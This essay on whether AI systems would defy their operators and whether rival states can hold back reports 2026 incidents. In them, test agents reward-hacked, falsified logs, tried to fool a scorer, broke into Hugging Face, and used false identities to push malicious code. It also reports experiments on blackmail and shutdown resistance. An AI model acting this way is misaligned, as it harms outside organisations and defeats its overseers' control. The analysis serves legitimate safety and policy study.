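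## Whether AI systems would act against their operators

A dead hand may be impossible to stop simply because its engineers designed it that way, but defiance, the fourth step towards a Skynet-style outcome, requires an AI system that works against its operators. For years, the case that AI would do this rested almost entirely on argument. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each reported that AI agents in their tests had attacked outsiders without instructions to do so. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. None of these agents controlled a weapon, but the attacks are the first substantial evidence from outside a staged experiment that AI systems would act against their operators.

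### From training to resistance

The argument that AI systems would defy their operators has three premises. The first is that training rewards behaviour but does not determine motives. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks, score what it does, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score does not depend on why the model acted as it did, and Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose that throughout 1,000 training exercises, a drone returns to base whenever it receives a recall order. It may have learned to obey recalls, or it may have learned to do whatever earns points, which in those exercises included returning. Its trainers could not tell which by watching the exercises.

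The second premise is that power and survival are useful for almost any goal. The third is that a capable system may therefore resist correction. For example, an uncrewed vessel might score 1 point for finding an enemy submarine and have a 60 per cent chance of finding one on a full patrol. Its operators recall it early on a quarter of its patrols, and those patrols score 0. The vessel averages 0.45 points per patrol if it always obeys and 0.60 if it ignores every recall.

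The operators could try to prevent this by subtracting 0.7 points whenever the vessel ignores a recall. That works if they always notice. If they notice only a fraction *d* of the violations, ignoring a recall is worth 0.6 − 0.7*d* points on average, which is positive when *d* is below about 86 per cent. The vessel then has a reason both to disobey and to hide it. This doesn't require a fear of death, because all its points come from submarines.

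But the calculation assumes that the vessel picks whatever action raises its score. Training may instead produce a set of habits, including a habit of obeying recalls, that no single goal explains. This is an empirical question, and for a long time there was little evidence. Rendall and colleagues report that Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

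### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Some prominent scientists think the argument confuses intelligence with ambition. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He thought a machine could be very good at solving problems and have no desire to rule anyone. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people want to dominate each other because they descend from social primates for whom dominance meant more offspring. In their view, AI lacks this drive because it has no such ancestry.

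Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quotes Pinker in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* and adds an objection from the science writer Michael Chorost. Chorost says an AI would need feelings to want anything, and that it would then be subject to rewards and punishments, including punishments from people when it behaved badly.

Torres (2017) argues in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that no serious AI safety researcher expects a machine to be evil or to crave dominance. Builders destroy ant colonies because they are in the way of new houses, not because the builders hate ants. An AI could also do harm without having feelings, as a heat-seeking missile does.

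This reply is consistent with most of what Pinker and LeCun say about drives. They are right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to rule, but the argument for power-seeking doesn't depend on such a wish. Their objection still raises the useful question of which systems have goals that power would help them achieve. A program that labels photographs finishes each job in a fraction of a second and would gain nothing from more computers, but an agent that works for days on a hard problem could gain a lot from them. Developers are training agents to do that kind of work.

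Chorost's point about punishment is less reassuring than it sounds. Training already consists of rewards and penalties, and it can reward the wrong thing.

Rendall and colleagues question another hope, that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover sound moral values for itself. They argue that philosophers dispute whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and that a system could recognise the right values without acting on them. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents did something like this on a small scale.

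### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To prove success, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from each other.

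The behaviour began earlier, in training. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces it to 8 May, when an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not access. The agent kept looking for a way to get them. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared software store, asking others to upload the file if they found it. Other agents discovered these notes and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board.

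OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who investigated linked it to agents using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused a complete outage of the store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

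METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two people to OpenAI's offices to investigate with a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained internal passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

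The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. They invented personal mailboxes, a system of vetoes, and digital signatures to stop agents from impersonating one another. The system often failed. For example, one agent invited objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither was close to a superintelligence.

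### What drove the agents

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and many of these are probably unsolvable because the flaw can't be exploited. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

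Training had taught the models to persist in this way. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the automated scoring rewarded the result. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a website that didn't let it set the time. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Developers call it reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that its designers did not intend. It illustrates the first premise of the argument, because the trainers rewarded finished tasks and the models learned that they could finish some by going beyond what they were allowed to do.

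OpenAI says that the agents' motive was to find solutions to their tasks, but METR found that most of them were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. According to METR, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could probably have cheated successfully on the first day. Much of what they did afterwards, including the attack on a real company, was an attempt to get past this nonexistent check.

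METR used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted passwords or computing infrastructure that the group could share.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The third figure fits the second premise closely. Passwords and computers were no use to these agents in themselves, but they might help with almost anything the group tried next. The group also recruited volunteers to risk ending their own runs so that it could find out how the scorer worked. One agent with plenty of budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its own chances might already be close to zero and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Under the power-seeking argument, survival is a means to a goal, so we would expect agents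 to give it up when that seemed to serve the goal, as these agents did. Their behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine that values survival for its own sake.

METR found that the agents, which wrote out their reasoning as they worked, often recorded that Hugging Face was off limits. This contradicts a Fortune (2026) heading that said the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. METR found at most six that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted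 one.

These findings have limits. Nobody knows how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produces its behaviour. The records contained many millions of words, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates that METR could examine and could remove confidential material from METR's report. METR did not study how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

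### False identities and mistaken simulations

Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident while running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

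In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic.

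Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of persistence on a hard task, as the cheating at OpenAI had been. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But it behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI also can't say how often the agents mistook the real world for part of the test.

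That confusion was central to the cases at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed over 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to be attacking simulated targets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says a configuration mistake in an outside contractor's test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

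One of the three models was Mythos 5, which at one point considered publishing a malicious software package. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the model recognised that this would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This differs from the failure at OpenAI, where agents recognised that a target was off limits and attacked it anyway. A model that acts on a false belief about where it is may not intend to defy anyone, but such a belief deserves suspicion when it permits the next step towards the model's goal.

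The incidents do not look like a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether they were. AI companies do benefit when people think their products are powerful. But AISI sells no models, its report embarrassed it, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* also notes that METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies.

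### How much defiance the incidents contain

The agents clearly met the first half of the definition of defiance. They acted against their operators' intentions, many recorded that they were doing so, and at OpenAI they acted together. Before 2026, a sceptic could reasonably say that no frontier model had done this outside a staged experiment.

The evidence that AI systems would work against attempts to correct or stop them is much weaker. The agents at OpenAI put a lot of effort into falsifying records. They developed a way to make a log show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, though the alterations were all apparently small trials. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, which is difficult to reconcile with METR's finding. In the cases METR saw, however,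 the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. They also often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading people. Mythos 5's edits to its posts come closer to resisting correction, although the person it was trying to mislead was an outsider, not one of its operators.

The records contain no sign of hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the incident, told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". One agent at OpenAI found that it could delete or restart some of Hugging Face's machines but held back on ethical grounds.

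The agents also did not establish themselves anywhere beyond their operators' reach. A large share of the runs at OpenAI ended on 12 July, and activity on the board fell sharply. But the information the agents had left behind remained, and after 13 July a new group found the board and adopted the first group's signature system. At AISI, too, an agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A group can therefore continue an unwanted project even if none of its members tries to survive, and stopping the members one by one would not end it.

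Humans eventually noticed in these cases, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended, and Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months. These delays weaken the argument of Eric Schmidt, who as Google's executive chairman dismissed fears of AI by asking whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off.

People who have studied the evidence disagree about how alarming it is. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required a rare combination of events. It reports that the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than 100-fold when it used the instructions and software that surround its public products. This is encouraging, but the tests were preliminary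 and run by the company itself. A hundredfold drop in participation would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to start the board in July.

### Experiments on deception and shutdown

Researchers had been provoking similar behaviour on purpose for some time. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The scenario left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. It also made the affair hard to miss, which would be rare in a real office.

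In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models disabled the shutdown program so that they could continue, and some did so even when told not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, models disabled the program up to 97 per cent of the time.

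Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, argued that the models were confused by conflicting orders. The models had instructions to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. This is good evidence against a built-in drive for self-preservation. But the same confusion could arise in military use, because a commander who assigns a mission and later cancels it also gives two conflicting orders, and may be too rushed to clarify which takes priority.

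Another difficulty is that models can often detect when they are being tested. Rendall and colleagues cite Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), who trained models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that a user would want. In OpenAI's o3, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often included the conclusion that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better in those cases. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model treats the situation as real.

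Test awareness can distort results in either direction. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well, or it may misbehave because the scenario resembles a story about a dangerous AI. Mia Hopman and colleagues (2026) tried more realistic settings and found very little scheming, even when scheming would have benefited the model. Scheming became common when they added instructions that pushed the model to pursue its goals at all costs. So critics are right that the high percentages in these experiments are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary work.

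The summer's incidents weaken one part of that criticism. Nobody at OpenAI or AISI was trying to provoke misconduct, although both had accidentally created some of the same conditions: an important goal, no permitted way of reaching it, and safeguards switched off. Ordinary testing had not predicted the result either. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

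### Whether military systems would differ

None of these reported incidents or experiments involved a weapon, and many military systems could not behave this way. The software that recognises tanks for a missile has no concept of an operator, cannot write a plan and runs for only a few minutes. It can direct the missile to the wrong vehicle by mistake, but it cannot decide to mislead the people who launched it. If armed forces used only such narrow software, the argument about power-seeking would hardly apply to their systems.

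They are also buying general models from the laboratories where the incidents happened, and the Department of War wants the newest ones soon after release. A general model stays general even when an army gives it a narrow job. GPT-5.6 Sol was a public product before some copies of it helped attack Hugging Face.

Armed forces keep their most sensitive computers on closed networks, which should make it much harder for an agent there to reach a company like Hugging Face. But OpenAI also believed that its agents were isolated, and a military network contains more dangerous things to reach. Isolated agents also still need access to whatever their work requires, and at OpenAI the weak point was the shared store that supplied their software.

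Stricter testing is a more promising difference. Weapons have to pass tests under realistic conditions, and a military customer could insist on seeing how an agent behaves when its task is impossible. That test would be very important because impossible tasks are common in war. An agent might be told to find a missile launcher that has already left, or to restore a radio link that the enemy has destroyed. The ExploitGym agents began looking for ways around their limits when they faced impossible tasks. OpenAI also identified long missions and large groups of cooperating agents as factors, and armed forces actively want both.

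Tests would also have to deal with models confusing simulation and reality. Since real battles are rare, military AI would do most of its training in war games. A model that had fought thousands of simulated wars might mistake a real one for another exercise, as Mythos 5 apparently mistook a real network for a simulated one. Mistaking an exercise for a war could be just as dangerous if the system had access to real weapons.

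Military users may also remove some of the protections that ordinary customers get. OpenAI and AISI switched off the filters against cyberattacks to measure attack skills, and a military cyber unit would want the filters off to use those skills. The Pentagon's demand for models without restrictions beyond the law could also mean fewer protections, although it would not necessarily remove the instructions that kept OpenAI's public products within bounds.

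Enemies will also try to mislead an army's AI. Rendall and colleagues note extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate frontier models. At AISI, an agent tried to plant hidden instructions where other companies' AI coding tools might read and follow them, and a hostile intelligence service could do the same to an army's planning system. A system redirected by the enemy would act against its operators without having a misaligned goal of its own. The operators might struggle to distinguish this from misalignment, which they would need to do in order to know whether to improve security or change the system's training.

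Secrecy might be the most important difference, because disclosure helped companies find breaches in 2026. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI published its first account, and found a breach from April. If OpenAI had been a secret weapons laboratory, Anthropic might not have looked. A military that discovered similar behaviour in its agents would have strong reasons to tell nobody, since the news would show its enemies where to attack. If it kept quiet, a rival that had bought or stolen a similar model would have no warning.

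## Whether rival states can hold back

A military that finds its AI agents evading their limits has reasons to keep quiet, but it also has a reason to warn its rivals. If a rival's agents do the same and nobody can contain them, the damage will spread beyond that rival's borders. The argument that rivalry makes states act hastily depends on competition outweighing their shared interest in preventing such damage.

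Rival states share an interest in preventing only some failures of AI control. A country at war would benefit if its enemy's drones turned on their own side. But it would lose from failures that spread or that could set off a nuclear exchange, and these matter most for a Skynet-style outcome.

### What the Cold War rivals shared and hid

In the early 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off the weapon. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a speech at an arms-control conference, where the Soviet Union could learn of them. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, but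 it is hard to tell how much the American information contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep officers from firing without permission.

A much larger proposal had already failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or supervise every dangerous use of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs only after inspections and penalties were in place, and no country could veto the penalties. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto. It had no bomb yet, so the plan would have stopped its research while the Americans kept their weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

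The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not set up inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of them later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

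An agreement to slow down AI would raise the question of who stops first, as the Baruch Plan did. Without inspections, it would also be as easy to break as the Biological Weapons Convention. Sharing safety methods avoids both problems because neither country has to stop anything. For example, one country could give another a technique for detecting models that behave well only when they are being tested. This is somewhat riskier than sharing locks for nuclear weapons, because an army that can control its AI better may also deploy it sooner.

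The balance of power affects what rivals are willing to discuss. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how American nuclear policy in the 1940s and 1950s aimed to lock in the country's lead. Serious arms control came only after that lead had largely disappeared and each side's new weapons were making both less secure. If AI followed this pattern, the United States would have little interest in limits while it thought it could stay ahead. The treaties that followed could also lapse, as New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, did in February 2026.

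### The pauses of 2026

The best recent evidence that competitors can hold back comes from companies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the part of its reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got round an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

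These decisions count against the claim that a company in a race can never stop. OpenAI gave up time and a product launch while its competitors kept releasing models. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues does not allow for such a change of course. But both companies stopped after their own systems broke into other people's computers, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. They also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run.

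Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Each company accepted the measure that would barely slow it down and left further slowing to a joint agreement.

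The US government did not take up the call to slow down. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might usefully discover that a company had cut its testing short, but the accord concerns how companies check their own work and does not restrain the Pentagon.

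Trump again opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He described the technology, which he prefers to call super intelligence, or SI, as "almost completely good" and said "we have to watch it".

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump dislikes regulation, but he has discussed AI risks with China. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think such talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That benefit may help justify the talks to policymakers in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

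The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Trade officials are a less natural choice if the rivalry is about weapons than if it is mainly about markets. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents, continue the dialogue and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

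The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would see an attack on critical infrastructure from American computers. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate.

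The United States and China would need more than a telephone line to warn each other of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and to employ technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

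Even with a good communication channel, governments can only share what they know. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended. If the target had been Chinese, an American official who answered the phone during the attack could honestly have denied knowing about it, and Beijing might have thought the official was lying.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes it. China's account says that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems,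 according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. If a single approval is enough, both armies could probably comply without changing anything they do.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported from the White House that the next round of the AI dialogue was due by November. The two sides later set it for the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Three days before that date, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as upcoming and suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is not clear whether the delegations met as planned.

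The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed specific items expected on the agenda for the November US-China AI talks. These were a shared definition of major risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be the closest parallel yet to the American sharing of information about nuclear locks.

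Neither side seems ready to go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead in AI, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has given up on winning. Chan says confidence in the American lead gives Trump more freedom to approve such talks, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

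The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The main talks, held in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, work by consensus, so any member can block a result. Their latest mandate was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by that year. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, and Russia voted against. China and the Netherlands issued a statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

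China gives up little by supporting a ban, because it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. Its position papers limit them to lethal, indiscriminate weapons that act without any human control, cannot be switched off once started, and learn in ways people do not expect. That definition comes close to describing Skynet, so the ban would still let armies buy almost every autonomous weapon they want.

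### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested a form of restraint that needs much less goodwill. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this, so none tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are fairly easy to attack.

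The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly damage a training run, or openly launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of a data centre. As a last resort, it could destroy the data centre with missiles. To keep the conflict limited, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the steps clear in advance and build their largest data centres far from cities.

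Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to sabotage its rival's superintelligence before it is finished and able to defend itself. Nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on acting first, because a country that fails to see an attack coming can still retaliate from its submarines. A saboteur has to notice the rival's bid in time, decide to attack, and succeed. If each step had an independent 70 per cent chance, all three would happen only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). The 70 per cent figure is invented, but it illustrates how a threat can be fairly credible at every step and still leave the rival a good chance of completing its superintelligence.

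Detecting a rival's progress is difficult because the decisive advances may not be visible. Spies can find a new data centre, but a better training method might fit in a few pages of code and run on computers that a company already has. A state could also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and sabotage it, which would give a country that was not racing a reason to start.

Red lines would be hard to set even if each side could see everything the other was doing. AI systems take over research from people gradually, so there is no single clear event, like a nuclear explosion, to use as the line. A state that set its line early would constantly have to sabotage ordinary commercial work, while one that set it late might have only weeks to act. Governments could agree on a threshold such as AI systems that improve themselves with no human involvement, but a company could keep a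 few people nominally in charge and claim it had not crossed the line.

Escalation may be the most serious objection. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's leading systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. If so, the threat is least credible early on, when an attack would be most likely to work, and becomes credible only when the target has the most to lose and may retaliate. They also cite conflicting views on whether cyberattacks could stop a project at all. A project with copies of its model in several places could recover from losing any one copy.

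Rogue agents would make this stand-off more dangerous. If both governments expected sabotage, a break-in that an AI agent carried out without orders would look like the first step of an attack. MAIM would therefore make the incident channel more necessary, but it would also make messages sent through the channel harder to believe, since a real saboteur would claim that its agents had escaped. A country that feared sabotage would also have good reason to hide its data centres, which would make its progress harder for others to judge.

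MAIM could still be useful as a warning to anyone who expects to win a race without interference. It makes the comfortable American lead in Aschenbrenner's plan look much less secure. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to doubt that winning would be safe. He wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a system a thousand times smarter than people. If he is right, successful deterrence between states would only postpone the control problem.

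### What inspectors could check

Most kinds of restraint become easier if each side can see what the other is doing. Fujimoto and Benz show how missile inspections once made this possible. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from the outside, but their different warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector, and any trained expert could confirm the result.

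Inspectors cannot tell from a weapon's hardware whether it complies with a limit on AI. Two drones can have the same body, camera and chip even if only one waits for a person to approve each target. The difference is in the software, which an army can change back as soon as the inspectors leave. Inspectors also cannot determine how a large model will behave in battle by examining it. Researchers are trying to translate the inner workings of models into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

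Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identify three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and may give less weight to national interests. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that need large facilities, whereas AI is digital. And AI changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finish it. The contrast between physical and digital is only partly true of frontier models, because training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Few factories can make these chips, and satellites can detect the data centres and their power lines.

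Governments could register advanced chips when they leave the factory and later check where they are. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to also check what the chips had been doing. Each chip would occasionally save a small record of the model it was training. The owner would keep a full account of the training, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to see whether the results matched the chip's records. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a banned project used 1 per cent of the registered chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

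Unregistered chips are the weak point, because no sample can include them. American investigators are already looking into the alleged smuggling of advanced chips, and Bessent says China is ordering few of Nvidia's H200s while it develops its own chip industry. As that industry grows, American sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips, so the count will depend on Chinese cooperation. A chip's location also may not show who is using it, since Chinese organisations have rented computing power in other countries' data centres. The United States introduced new restrictions on such rentals in 2026, which suggests it can detect at least some of them.

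Chip inspections are much better suited to preventing a loss of control that starts in a laboratory than one that starts with military use. They could reveal an attempt to train an enormous new model, but a finished model needs far fewer chips to run. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently carried a single Nvidia chip, and inspectors could not find every such device in a war zone.

Fujimoto and Benz think the time for AI arms control may not have come yet, and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime. These make countries more open with each other without limiting what they may build. For instance, two armies could warn each other before testing autonomous ships near a disputed coast, so that a navigation fault is not mistaken for an attack. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could one day help monitor arms control agreements, although each side would have to trust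 the monitoring system, which raises the control problem again.

### A company's pause and a state at war

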